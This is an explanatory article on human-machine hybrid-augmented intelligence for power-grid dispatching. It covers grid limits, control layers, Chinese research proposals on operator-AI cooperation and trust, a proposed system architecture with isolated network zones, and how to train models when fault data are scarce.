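# Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence in power-system dispatching: concept, division of labour and verification

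## What does a power-system dispatcher do, and what is automated already?

Power-system dispatchers, also called operators, run an electricity grid from a control room. They schedule generation, watch flows and voltages, and order corrections, working in shifts around the clock at the companies that run the high-voltage network. Most of the second-by-second control of a grid is already automatic. Operators handle the decisions that remain, which they have minutes to make, often with more possible actions than anyone could study in that time. Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, which Chinese grid researchers have developed most fully, is a proposal to pair operators with AI systems for these decisions. The AI systems would perceive, predict and recommend, while people would supervise, correct and decide.

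### The limits a grid has to respect

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three constraints that hold everywhere on a grid at all times. Generation must equal consumption, no equipment may carry more than its thermal limit, and voltage must stay within a set range.

The first constraint is that power must enter the grid as fast as it leaves, because the wires store no energy. Any shortfall is met by energy from the spinning mass of the generators, which slow down. Since the generators turn in step, the frequency of the alternating current falls across the whole interconnected grid, and a surplus raises it. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, compares such a grid to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency.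 The nominal frequency is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. A deviation of about 2 Hz would probably bring down the entire grid, according to Kelly and colleagues, and the tolerance in normal operation is far tighter. The European Union's 2017 regulation on running transmission systems sets a standard range of 0.05 Hz either side of nominal for continental Europe.

The second constraint is heat. A line heats up in proportion to the square of the current it carries, and a hot conductor expands and sags. If it sags far enough, the current can jump to the ground. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 blackout in North America to this. Each line therefore has a rating, an upper limit on the power it may carry. Disconnecting a line that exceeds its rating protects the line, but the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining routes and may overload them, which is how cascading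 failures start. An operator also cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen customer, because power divides among the available paths according to their electrical resistance.

Voltage is more local and depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Too little reactive power makes voltage sag and, in the worst case, collapse, while too much raises it until equipment disconnects to prevent damage. For 300 to 400 kV lines in continental Europe, the EU regulation sets a voltage range of 90 to 105 percent of the nominal value.

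The grid must stay within these limits now and, under the N-1 rule, after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Operators therefore normally run lines below their ratings, to leave room for power that a failure elsewhere would shift onto them. European grid companies must simulate the losses on an agreed list at least once every 15 minutes. If any of these losses would breach a limit even after the available corrections, the grid is in an "alert" state, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Once an element has failed, the company must make the weakened grid secure against the next loss as soon as possible. The regulation suspends the N-1 rule for the time needed to prepare and carry out the correction, and operators do much of their real-time work in that interval.

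### Who acts at which speed

| Time scale | What or who acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays | Disconnect faulty equipment |
| First minute | Spinning mass of generators, then their speed controls | Halt the change in frequency |
| Seconds to about 10 minutes | Automatic generation control, automatic voltage control | Bring frequency back to nominal, hold voltages near their set values |
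| Minutes to hours | Operators | Relieve overloads, restore security, call up reserves |
| A day ahead | Planners and markets | Schedule generation, prepare for outages and expected congestion |

When the grid loses a generator, which NERC says happens daily, several of these layers respond. Energy stored in the rotating machines covers the shortfall for the first seconds. Governors, devices on individual generators that work much like cruise control in a car, then raise output. This stops the frequency from falling further but does not return it to its nominal value.

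That last step belongs to automatic generation control, a program in the control room's software. It computes a quantity in megawatts called the area control error. Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, that sets how much each area must contribute to holding the common frequency. In NERC's worked example, an area has agreed to import 300 MW, but 310 MW flows in, the frequency is 60.01 Hz and B is −50. The first term is −10 MW. The second is 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. Subtracting it leaves an error of −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. The software repeats the calculation at least every six seconds and signals generators to raise or lower their output. The formula does not include the loading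 of individual lines, so a line can overheat even when the grid is perfectly balanced.

Voltage control is less uniformly automatic. Regulators on generators respond within seconds, but operators may have to switch other equipment themselves. This difference mattered on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid companies, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that ended in rapid voltage increases and a cascade of generator disconnections. According to the timeline in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), 355 MW of generation disconnected at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

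Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators there connect these large coils by hand. Some were out of service because voltage had been low during earlier oscillations. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch in the rest. Automatic load shedding started, but it could not stop a failure caused by overvoltage. A recommendation to an operator would hardly have helped in those 24 seconds either. If one could have helped, it would have been earlier, after the first significant voltage swings began at about 10:30.

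Planning, at the slow end of the table, is needed because large power stations cannot start instantly and maintenance takes lines out of service. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) notes that grid companies anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. In real time, the operator mostly handles problems that planners did not foresee.

### The software in the control room

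Operators monitor and control the grid through the energy management system, the control room's central software. IEEE's *Energy Management Systems* notes that the same name also covers software that controls heating and machinery in buildings and factories. The grid system's lower layer, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects measurements, switch positions and alarms from substations, typically every two to six seconds, and sends commands back.

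IEEE's *Power system control* lists the applications that run on top of this. They include automatic generation control; state estimation, which fits a consistent picture of the whole grid to incomplete and slightly inaccurate measurements; contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one element after another; and optimal power flow, which searches for the cheapest pattern of generation that respects the limits. Under European law, the grid is in an emergency state if monitoring, switching or security-analysis tools fail for more than 30 minutes, even if every flow and voltage is within range.

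These applications are better at finding a problem than at choosing among remedies. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes highly trained engineers who have simulations and forecasts but few decision aids, which would recommend an action and leave the decision to them. Kelly and colleagues add that existing optimisation software is too slow for real-time use over short horizons, so operators typically rely on experience and their own mental model of the grid.

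### An overload on two lines

A small example shows what remains for the operator. Three identical parallel lines, each rated at 500 MW, carry a total of 1,000 MW from a windy region to a city, or about 333 MW each. If one line were lost, the other two would each carry 500 MW, exactly their rating, so the lines satisfy the N-1 rule with no margin.

Protection equipment disconnects one of the three lines before the operator has read the alarm, and no limit is breached. Then wind output rises by 100 MW. Automatic generation control turns down power stations near the city to keep supply equal to demand, so the two remaining lines carry 1,100 MW, or 550 MW each. Frequency is normal, but each line is 10 percent over its rating and, at constant voltage, produces about 21 percent more heat than at its limit.

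The operator then uses corrective control, which means acting after a breach to bring the grid back within its limits. The operator has three broad options.

- Switch the network layout. Opening or closing lines, or splitting a substation so that its connections form separate groups, can push 100 MW onto another route. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the surrounding grid has a route with room.
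- Shift generation. Plants in the windy region reduce output by 100 MW and plants near the city raise theirs by the same amount. Each line returns to 500 MW. Someone has to pay for the more expensive power.
- Cut load. Disconnecting 100 MW of demand in the city, with a matching reduction in the windy region, has the same effect on the lines. It also leaves customers without electricity, which makes it the last resort.

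This order, from least to most costly, comes from Kelly and colleagues. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), dispatchers in France also ask consumers to change their electricity use, which is milder than disconnecting them. Whichever option the operator prefers, a security check should come before the instruction, to calculate whether the grid would stay within its limits afterwards.

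Removing the 100 MW ends the overload, but the system still does not meet the N-1 rule. If a second line tripped, the last one would have to carry 1,000 MW on a rating of 500 MW. To meet the rule again, the operator would have to cut the total to 500 MW or get the third line back.

The case simplifies two things. Real parallel lines seldom share power equally, because the split depends on their electrical properties, so one line may reach its limit while another has room. Real equipment also often has short-term ratings, which allow an overload for a limited time. The EU regulation lets grid companies rely on these ratings after a failure if they have a correction ready that will take effect in time. The case has no short-term ratings, so 550 MW breaches the limit immediately.

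### Why the work is getting harder

On a real grid the list of options is far longer. A network with only 20 lines, each either in or out of service, has just over a million possible layouts, not counting substation splits or changes in generator output. Grid conditions also vary. In a keynote at a US government summit, reported by POWER magazine in July 2026, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory put the number of plausible scenarios in the billions and said that operators evaluate only a few of them.

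Wind and solar output depends on the weather, and the plants are often far from the cities they supply. They also connect to the grid through power electronics. The rotating mass of a conventional generator slows any change in frequency, whereas an inverter, the device that connects a solar park or a battery, does so only if its controls imitate the effect. More than 45 GW of inverter-connected capacity joined the North American grid in 2024, according to a NERC report summarised by the American Public Power Association. The Iberian blackout exposed a related weakness in many Spanish renewable plants, which absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output regardless of the voltage.

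Demand has also become less predictable. The American Public Power Association reported that during 2025 data centres twice cut their consumption by more than 1,000 MW on their own initiative, and many more times by over 100 MW. Each of the two larger cuts exceeds the combined load on the three lines in the example. Spare capacity may also shrink. Robb (2026), testifying for NERC, said that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses may struggle to have enough supply over the next decade. This is mainly a planning problem, but an operator with fewer idle power stations has less generation to shift.

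### Three kinds of AI

Supervised learning fits a program to examples with known answers so that it can estimate the answer in a new case. In dispatching, a program fitted to past weather and the wind output that followed can forecast tomorrow's wind output.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The agent observes the state of the grid, switches a line or shifts generation, and receives a score for security and cost. It trains in a simulator because trial and error on a live grid is unacceptable. The AlphaZero paper describes a dispatching assistant that proposes switching actions in less than a second, shows their likely effect and leaves the choice to the operator. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, combined a similar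 switching agent with software for shifting generation. They concede that use in a real control room is still a long way off.

A large language model learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and can then answer questions and write prose. In a control room, it could find the operating procedure that fits an alarm and draft the instruction for the operator to review. A well-written draft can still contain a switching step that would load a line beyond its rating, so every switching step needs to be checked with a power-flow calculation.

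## What is hybrid-augmented intelligence, and why was it proposed for dispatching?

Hybrid-augmented intelligence is a design in which human judgement is a working part of an AI system, so that the person and the program correct and extend each other. An operator can accept or reject a forecast, a switching proposal or a drafted instruction from any kind of AI. In a control room with hybrid-augmented intelligence, the operator's correction would also change what the program recommends next time, and the program's analysis would add to what the operator knows about the grid.

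### Two forms of the idea

In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) used the term for systems in which people and computers cooperate to form an intelligence of "1 + 1 > 2". Early examples included exoskeletons and surgery shared between people and machines. Pan also thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years.

A fuller account followed in early 2017, in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* by Zheng, Liu, Ren and colleagues. The paper argues that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people, because the problems people face are uncertain, vulnerable and open. It therefore recommends that designers bring either people or a model of human cognition into the AI system.

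Hybrid-augmented intelligence that brings in people is called the human-in-the-loop form. *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) outlines how it works. The system attaches a confidence level to its output. When confidence is low, a person adjusts the system's parameters, which feeds a correction back into the computation.

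In the form based on a model of cognition, engineers try to build intuition, causal reasoning and memory into the program itself, and nobody has to be present. Zheng and colleagues discuss self-driving cars as a use. Only the human-in-the-loop form gives an operator a role. In *Mutually trustworthy human-machine knowledge automation and hybrid augmented intelligence*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) chose this form for dispatching.

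### From a national plan to grid research

In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan for AI development up to 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan lists five fields in which China was to make important progress by 2020: big data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid enhanced intelligence and autonomous systems. Pan had named the same five a year earlier. Under hybrid intelligence, the plan calls for research on keeping "the human in the loop", on intuitive reasoning and on the evolution of knowledge, all of which Zheng and colleagues had also discussed. Its proposed platforms for this kind of AI include one for the security of nuclear power operations but none for grid dispatching.

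Research funding brought hybrid-augmented intelligence into dispatching. Fan and colleagues acknowledge project 2018AAA0101500 of the National Key R&D Program. Wang and colleagues acknowledge 2018AAA0101504, which appears to be part of the same project, and a State Grid Corporation of China project on the theory of human-in-the-loop dispatching. Guo Jianbo, deputy chief engineer of State Grid, is an author of both papers. He is also the first author of *Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence for Power System Dispatching* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the broadest statement of the idea. That paper had other funding and includes a contributor from Zheng's university.

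Guo was also a guest editor of the Chinese Society for Electrical Engineering's *Special Issue on Hybrid-augmented Intelligence in Power Systems Operation and Control*, for which papers were due by January 2023. Much of the literature thus comes from a connected group of researchers, so agreement between their papers is not independent confirmation. The invitation for papers describes several basic problems as unsolved, including how to model the way people and machines behave at work and how to give both the same model of the grid.

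### The argument for dispatching

Guo and colleagues argue that AI models of power grids are hard to trust and interpret because grids are uncertain, open and vulnerable. They conclude that AI alone cannot meet the safety requirements of dispatching, so people have to supervise and interact with it.

Uncertainty, openness and vulnerability are not enough to show that a decision needs a person. The grid does have all three, since renewable output varies, the network keeps changing and one failure can spread. But protection relays and automatic generation control work on the same grid, and nobody approves their individual actions.

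A better dividing line is how well defined the problem is. According to Wang and colleagues, current AI suits decisions with enough training data, a clear objective and distinct boundaries. Correcting the area control error nearly fits that description, but choosing whether to reroute power, pay for more expensive generation or disconnect customers does not, because someone must first decide how to weigh the consequences. Fan and colleagues similarly leave protection and fast control to an automatic inner loop and propose hybrid intelligence only for the slower outer loop, where operators already take part.

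Learned models are programs fitted to data. Grids spend most of their time near a few typical operating patterns, so their records contain plenty of ordinary data and very few faults or extreme conditions. A model trained on these records is least accurate in the cases that matter most for security. Wang and colleagues add that labelling data takes a lot of work, that a model trained for one problem seldom transfers to another, and that the reasoning of a large neural network is opaque to the people who would have to approve its output.

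The paper also presents some evidence of its own, from reinforcement-learning agents trained on a simulated grid with 36 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The agents took 35 milliseconds per decision on average and found effective actions in most scenarios, but they did less well in extreme ones. The paper suggests several possible reasons but gives no failure rate, so it is unclear how serious this weakness is.

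Some of these problems can be fixed without an operator. As Fan and colleagues point out, power engineers have more accurate simulators than transport researchers do, and can use them to generate the faults missing from the records. An engineer can also check a proposed action with a power-flow calculation, even if the program cannot explain it. But a simulator produces only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to include, and late and incomplete measurements from a real grid also affect the power-flow calculation.

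Zheng and colleagues argue in general that no machine, however intelligent, can fully replace humans. Wang and colleagues' argument for dispatching rests mostly on the limits of current techniques, so it weakens as models generalise better and become more explainable.

The conclusion that people must be part of the computation also depends on operators being strong where the program is weak. Fan and colleagues say people can reason logically, understand the real environment and work with incomplete information. They also warn that operators' psychological and physical condition affects their decisions, and that operators can make mistakes during grid failures and extreme weather. A learned model is likely to need help in those same conditions.

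### Does adding a person repair the failure?

Wang and colleagues tested a program working with an operator on a simulated 62-bus region of a larger Chinese grid. In an emergency, the operator acted at once. Otherwise, the program proposed an action, which the system carried out only if it agreed with operators' experience and passed a simulation. If the action failed either check, the operator acted instead.

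Working alone, the program relieved an overloaded line by switching the network layout. Another important line later exceeded its limit, but the program found no effective action, and the simulated grid collapsed. In the combined run, the program's first switching action did not agree with experience, so the operator shifted generation instead. When the other line later overloaded, the program's proposal passed both checks and removed the overload.

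This is a good result for the combination, but it comes from one scenario. The paper reports no run with the operator alone, so a competent operator might have done just as well without the program. The first overload was also on a line that operators already knew overloaded easily. Their experience was useful in keeping the program from a poor choice in a familiar situation, but this is little evidence of how the combination would handle a state new to both the operators and the program.

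In such a state, operators share some of the program's difficulties. They gain much of their experience in the same ordinary conditions that fill the training data, and extreme events are rare for them too. They can, however, reason from the physics of the grid, doubt a measurement or telephone a power station. All of this takes time, and the final 24 seconds of the Iberian blackout left no time for it.

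*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators*, by researchers at the French grid company RTE, explains the difference using psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking, which people use most of the time, and slow, deliberate thinking, which they use in unusual situations. Current learned models resemble fast thinking, so the operator would contribute the slow thinking. However, experienced operators also rely heavily on intuition and may overlook information that calls for more thought, while novices deliberate more and can act too late.

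Someone also has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar. If the system calls the operator only when its confidence is low, it will not call when its confidence is high but its answer is wrong. The French researchers warn that operators who seldom solve problems by hand lose practice. An operator can therefore correct a model's failure if they notice it in time and can draw on more than routine experience, such as a simulation of the alternatives, but having an operator does not guarantee either condition.

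Another reason the French paper gives for keeping operators in charge is that running a critical system requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which only people can reasonably provide today. This argument holds even if the operator never improves a decision. It supports the operator's right to refuse an action, but it does not require people and programs to learn from each other.

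### Mutual trust and its four supports

To work with a program whose reasoning they cannot follow, operators need grounds for relying on it. Wang and colleagues call this condition mutual trust and name four things that support it.

- Division of functions. People define problems with clear boundaries and enough data, which machines then solve. People keep the more abstract work, such as deciding which actions a program may consider at all.
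- Rules of conduct. A program has to follow the operating rules of the grid whenever it makes or carries out a decision. Engineers also need standards for judging its behaviour and regular inspections of its data and algorithms. The paper says that rules for assigning responsibility to machines and hybrid systems hardly exist yet.
- Mutual explanation. The program presents its reasoning in terms that an operator understands. Operators' knowledge goes the other way as symbols, formal language or worked examples that a program can use.
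- Verification of decisions. Engineers compare decisions with past cases and try them out in a large number of virtual scenarios before anyone relies on them.

If trust is "mutual", the machine's trust in the operator can only be a rule for how much weight the system gives the operator's input, because a program does not trust as a colleague would. Fan and colleagues would base this weight partly on an assessment of the operator's skill and physical state, which raises questions that a rule for judging software does not.

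Explanations and verification also serve different purposes. Explanations can make operators more willing to accept a recommendation without making it any better, and the French researchers warn that persuasive advice could lead staff to rely on a system too heavily. Verification tests the recommended action, so it can catch a wrong recommendation even when the explanation is plausible. But if verification uses the same inaccurate grid data as the program, it may repeat the program's mistake.

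In the 62-bus simulation, Wang and colleagues used a division of functions, a rule for emergencies and two checks on each proposed action. The procedure had no step in which the program explained its choice to the operator, so the simulation did not demonstrate mutual explanation, the hardest of the four to provide with current neural networks.

### Knowledge that people and machines improve together

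A program can be trustworthy when it is installed and out of date a year later because the grid has changed. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Knowledge Evolution Technology Based on Hybrid-augmented Intelligence*. They use "knowledge evolution" to mean that people and machines build and keep revising a shared body of knowledge. They see this as the foundation for moving from today's "machine-aided" dispatching to hybrid dispatching.

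They summarise the design as "one framework, two passageways, and one reasoning mechanism". The paper names four technologies for it: a framework for organising knowledge, and methods for acquiring it, explaining it and reasoning with it. The two passageways are presumably acquisition, which brings operators' knowledge into the system, and explanation, which conveys the machine's findings to operators.

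Suppose a program proposes rerouting 100 MW to relieve the two overloaded lines from the previous section, and the operator refuses because a maintenance crew will need that route in an hour. An ordinary decision aid might make the same proposal the next day. A system with knowledge evolution would add the operator's reason to the shared knowledge, and the program would check for planned maintenance before proposing the route again. The program might also find in thousands of simulations that splitting a certain substation relieves the lines whenever the wind is strong. If it could show which flows change and why, operators could start using the measure themselves.

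The reason for a refusal is the valuable part and the hardest to obtain. Wang and colleagues describe one method, which is to collect data on operators' behaviour and train the program on it. Such data show what an operator did but often not why, and a program that imitates operators will pick up their bad habits along with the good ones. Asking operators to write down their reasons would give better knowledge, but it would add work when they have the least time for it. Somebody also has to remove entries that no longer apply, such as when the maintenance crew has finished. Yao and colleagues offer research directions and possible methods for the four technologies. The practical test would be whether the shared knowledge stays correct as the grid changes.

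### Two other conceptions

Control rooms have added software piece by piece, and operators now watch dozens of displays and work out for themselves which alarms belong together. The French proposal, *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators*, describes an alternative called "hypervision", in which software combines the information and presents the operator with tasks on a single interface. Each task shows a problem, its priority, the time left, the available actions and their expected effect. Operators can add tasks, reorder them and pass them to colleagues.

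In the paper's example, forecasts at 7:00 show that an incident in one area of a grid could cause overloads at about 9:00. Three remedies would still work after the event. In another area, a problem could occur at about 8:30, and the only remedy has to start beforehand, so the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. No line is overloaded yet, so a system that reports only limit violations would show nothing. With hypervision, the operator would see two tasks with different deadlines and could weigh acting early against the chance that the forecast changes.

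Like the Chinese proposals, this one includes two-way interaction. The assistant may ask what the operator intends, learn from feedback and report afterwards how the grid responded to an action. The operator still makes the decisions, and the paper recommends that operators regularly solve problems manually to maintain their skills. Fan and colleagues, however, would let the machine take over decision authority in some circumstances, such as when the operator is tired.

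In *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System Artificial Dispatcher*, Tomin, Kurbatsky and Negnevitsky (2018) propose a system that would fully or partly replace the operator. It would treat dispatching as a game against equipment failures, unpredictable renewable output and hackers. The system would have an advisory mode, a mode that acts without the operator's approval, and a combined mode in which operator and machine each take some of the actions. They write that in many cases it could replace the dispatcher, like an autopilot.

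Like the Chinese researchers, Tomin and colleagues want to combine human intelligence with the speed of automatic devices, and they worry about stress and the limits of human memory. They cite estimates that up to 50 percent of dispatchers' actions, mainly under stress, are too late or not effective enough, but they give no source, so the figure should carry little weight. They tested one component, a program that estimates how close a 118-bus test grid is to voltage collapse and how much reactive power it needs. The program estimated the reactive power in hundredths of a second, with an error of about 13 percent, while the traditional calculation took 30 to 40 minutes. This shows that a learned model can produce estimates quickly, but not that it can replace a dispatcher.

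Tomin and colleagues want automation to neutralise the human factor, whereas Wang and colleagues use the operator to check the machine. Neither paper compares the errors that operators, programs and combinations of the two make in the same grid states, including rare ones, which researchers would have to do to decide between the proposals.

### A new name for decision aids?

A sceptic could say that hybrid-augmented intelligence is a new name for an old idea. Engineers have built "dispatcher advisers" for many years, and according to Tomin and colleagues, the first intelligent ones were expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. Wang and colleagues expect that a system for real grids would also offer suggestions, running on top of the existing software, and that the operator would make the final decision in abnormal conditions. Guo and colleagues describe their test system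 as "decision support" for emergency control.

The term is also vague outside dispatching. Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence*, the web page of a Danish research centre, says that researchers have often defined it loosely, without a strict boundary to human-in-the-loop AI and related fields. One of the page's own criteria is that people and AI work on a task collectively, towards a goal of the whole system, which many decision aids would still meet. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* claims that the field can go "well beyond" decision support, and in dispatching, two features could justify that claim.

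One requirement is that operators and the program learn from each other. Retraining the program on new data is not enough, since many recommendation systems already do that. After some months of use, researchers could test whether operators solve new problems without the aid better than they did before. They could also check whether the program stops repeating a recommendation once an operator has explained what is wrong with it.

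The other feature is decision authority that moves between operator and machine as conditions change, instead of always staying with the operator. Aircraft autopilots already hand control back and forth with pilots, and a handover rule without any learning would be ordinary automation with an operator on standby. A system that combined learning with shifting authority would be more distinctive.

By this standard, the concept is still mostly a research programme. Fan and colleagues describe current dispatching as "human-dominated, machine-followed" and list two-way learning among future tasks. The 62-bus simulation partly met the standard. Authority shifted between machine and operator, with the machine acting when its proposal passed the checks and the operator acting otherwise. The program had also learned from records of operators' switching decisions, but the procedure had no step for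 operators to learn from the program.

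## How is a hybrid dispatching system built?

Fan and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a hybrid dispatching system. Their framework keeps the software that control rooms already use and adds an AI system and a digital twin, which is a simulation of the grid that runs on the grid's real data. They say that development is at an initial stage, and they leave building the twin to other researchers.

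### Two loops and four parts

The framework's inner loop consists of protection relays and automatic controls, which act with almost no human involvement. In the slower outer loop, the operator and the machine decide together.

Other Chinese engineers would also put learned models in the fast layer. In *Review and Prospect of Advanced Control Technologies for Digital Power Grid*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a central control layer for a network like China Southern Power Grid's that would assess the grid and choose a response within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. No operator can take part in a decision that fast, so people could only set the layer's limits beforehand. Xu and colleagues concede that computing power, communication and the reliability of the algorithms still hold back such a layer. They also warn that reinforcement-learning agents without built-in physical constraints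 may choose actions that breach the grid's limits.

Fan and colleagues' outer loop has four parts, which sit in two separate network zones.

| Part | What it contributes | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dispatching system | Measurements, automatic control, security checks, commands | Production zone |
| Digital twin | Network layout, physical model, past and current data | Management zone |
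| AI system | Model base and knowledge base | Management zone, with working copies in the production zone |
| Operator | Judgement, experience, final decision | Control room, with screens for systems in both zones |

The twin has five modes. In real-time mode it analyses the present state of the grid, and in planning mode it uses forecasts of renewable output and demand. Operators can use research mode to reconstruct a past fault and training mode to practise on simulated ones. Engineers use test mode to debug software.

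The AI system's model base stores trained programs that, for example, forecast wind output or propose switching actions. The knowledge base holds material that people can read, including operating rules and plans for handling faults. Engineers can write this knowledge as if-then rules or as three-part statements such as "line 2, ends at, substation B".

The operator counts as part of the system because information flows in both directions. The AI system would use the operator's decisions, along with assessments of the operator's skill and physical state, to divide the work.

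### Why the AI system stays outside the production zone

The AI system needs open-source software, weather forecasts and other material from the internet, while the dispatching system sends commands to grid equipment, so Fan and colleagues keep the two systems apart. Grid data leave the production zone through a one-way physical isolation device. Trained models and updated knowledge return through a second device that works in the opposite direction, and the dispatching system runs copies of them.

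Chinese regulation requires this kind of separation. The current rule, *电力监控系统安全防护规定* ("Provisions on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems", 2024), took effect on 1 January 2025 and replaced the 2014 version. In its revision note (*修订说明*), the National Development and Reform Commission explained that the growth of renewables had brought new kinds of business and operation, along with new security risks.

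The rule has four levels of protection. Zone I is for software that monitors and controls grid equipment in real time. Zone II is for software that works closely with Zone I and strongly affects the power supply but doesn't control equipment directly. Zones I and II form the production zone, and Zones III and IV form the management zone. Software for operational command, analysis and decisions needs at least Zone III protection. One-way isolation devices must separate the production and management zones, and no general-purpose network service may cross the boundary.

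Fan and colleagues' AI platform and twin fit the description of Zone III. But the rule does not mention AI, and a program whose recommendations feed directly into live dispatching might also fit Zone II. Running a copy of the finished model in the production zone would comply with the rule under either reading.

An intruder who took over the AI platform through a flaw in open-source software could read grid data and tamper with models in training. The intruder could not open an ordinary network connection to the dispatching system and switch off a line, but a corrupted model could still enter the production zone as a normal update. The isolation devices control how data cross the boundary but cannot check whether a model's recommendations are sound, so engineers have to test each model before they copy it there.

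### An overload on its way through the system

Fan and colleagues specify which systems exchange data but do not work through an emergency. In the earlier example, one of three parallel lines has tripped, and the other two carry 550 MW each on ratings of 500 MW. The path from measurement to command could then look like this:

1. The dispatching system collects new measurements.
2. It compares the flows with the ratings and raises an alarm. This step needs no AI, although a forecast of the rising wind could have given an earlier warning.
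3. A model in the production zone proposes two actions, which are to reroute 100 MW or to shift 100 MW of generation from the windy region to plants near the city. The knowledge base contains a note that a maintenance crew needs the alternative route, so the system drops the first action.
4. The twin applies the second action to its latest snapshot of the grid and calculates the flows. The shift ends the overload but does not meet the N-1 rule. The twin also tries a shift of 600 MW, which leaves 250 MW on each line and does meet it.
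5. The operator's screen shows both shifts with their costs, the resulting flows and the age of the snapshot.
6. The operator orders the first 100 MW at once, to end the overload, and telephones the power stations to find out how quickly they can provide the other 500 MW.
7. The dispatching system runs a security check on current measurements and sends the new output targets to the power stations.
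8. The system records the snapshot, the proposals, the operator's choice and the reason for it, and the flows that followed.

The separation of the zones complicates step 4. The model that proposes the action runs in the production zone and the twin runs in the management zone, so the model cannot query the twin directly. The snapshot has to cross into the management zone, and the result has to cross back unless the operator reads it on a screen connected to the twin and enters the command in the dispatching system.

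Fan and colleagues give no figure for the delay. A few seconds would matter little for a decision that takes minutes, but an older snapshot can reverse the answer. If the twin's data date from after the line tripped but before the wind picked up, they show the two remaining lines carrying 500 MW each, and the twin finds no overload even though one now exists. The screen in step 5 should therefore show the age of the data, and the last security check should run in the production zone. Fan and colleagues also suggest that the twin could absorb the analysis functions of today's dispatching software. The last check before a command would then also depend on data crossing the boundary, unless the production zone kept its own security check.

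Grid companies can avoid some of the delay by working out responses in advance. Xu and colleagues describe tables that list what to do after each expected failure. Preparing a table offline is cheap and lets engineers include operators' experience, but the responses tend to be overcautious and the table may not cover the failure that occurs. A computer can instead keep recalculating the table for current conditions, but Xu and colleagues say updates can still lag behind the grid when conditions change quickly or there is a lot of renewable generation.

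The copied models also become outdated when the grid company builds a line or rearranges a substation. The copy in the production zone reflects the old network until engineers retrain, test and transfer a new version. Xu and colleagues note that neural networks perform markedly worse when real conditions differ from the training data. Xie, in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists such differences and communication delays among the problems that can turn a model's error into a voltage violation or a shortage of reserves.

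Fan and colleagues propose updating a model when its measured performance falls or when work with operators shows that it needs correcting. That should work for a wind forecast, which can be checked against the next hour's weather. A model that recommends actions after rare faults gets so few real tests that it could be out of date for months before its measured performance fell.

### Too few faults to learn from

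The model in step 3 has to learn from overloads and faults, but grid records contain very few of them. Suppose a company has 10,000 records, of which ten show a fault. A program that always answers "no fault" is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses all ten faults. For this reason, Fan and colleagues list recall, the share of real faults that a program finds, alongside accuracy as a way to evaluate models.

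The simplest remedy is resampling, which changes the proportions in the existing data. Undersampling removes ordinary records. In the example, an even balance would leave ten ordinary records and ten faults, too few for most learned models. Oversampling adds fault records instead. A common method, SMOTE, takes a fault record *x* and a similar one *x′* and creates a new record between them:

*x*new = *x* + λ(*x′* − *x*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

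The new record may describe a state that no grid could be in. With 1,100 MW on the three parallel lines and the third line out, the flows are 550, 550 and 0 MW. With the second line out instead, they are 550, 0 and 550 MW. SMOTE would produce flows of 550, 275 and 275 MW halfway between these records. But if all three identical lines were carrying power, they would share it equally, at about 367 MW each. Fan and colleagues argue more generally that SMOTE cannot accurately represent the state of a grid, and they recommend resampling only when the imbalance is slight.

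Simulation avoids impossible states because the simulator calculates power flows from the physics of the network. Engineers can use operators' experience to choose which faults to simulate. They can vary the conditions with Monte Carlo methods, which draw values such as wind output and demand at random.

The simulator's errors then become part of the training data. Xu and colleagues point out that renewable plants are making accurate models harder to build and that detailed simulation of a large grid is slow. Before the Iberian blackout, for example, a model trained on a simulator that assumed all Spanish renewable plants actively controlled voltage would have overestimated the grid's safety. If the same simulator had also served as the twin in step 4, the model's bad advice would probably have passed the check.

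The third remedy is to generate samples with a neural network. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces artificial records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Fan and colleagues cite uses in forecasting where demand will arise, producing scenarios of renewable output and assessing grid security. Data on demand and renewable output are plentiful, but a network trained on ten faults can do little more than vary those ten. Its samples may also pass the second program's test without obeying the laws of power flow. Engineers could identify the impossible samples with a power-flow calculation, but this check would not add any kind of fault missing from the original records.

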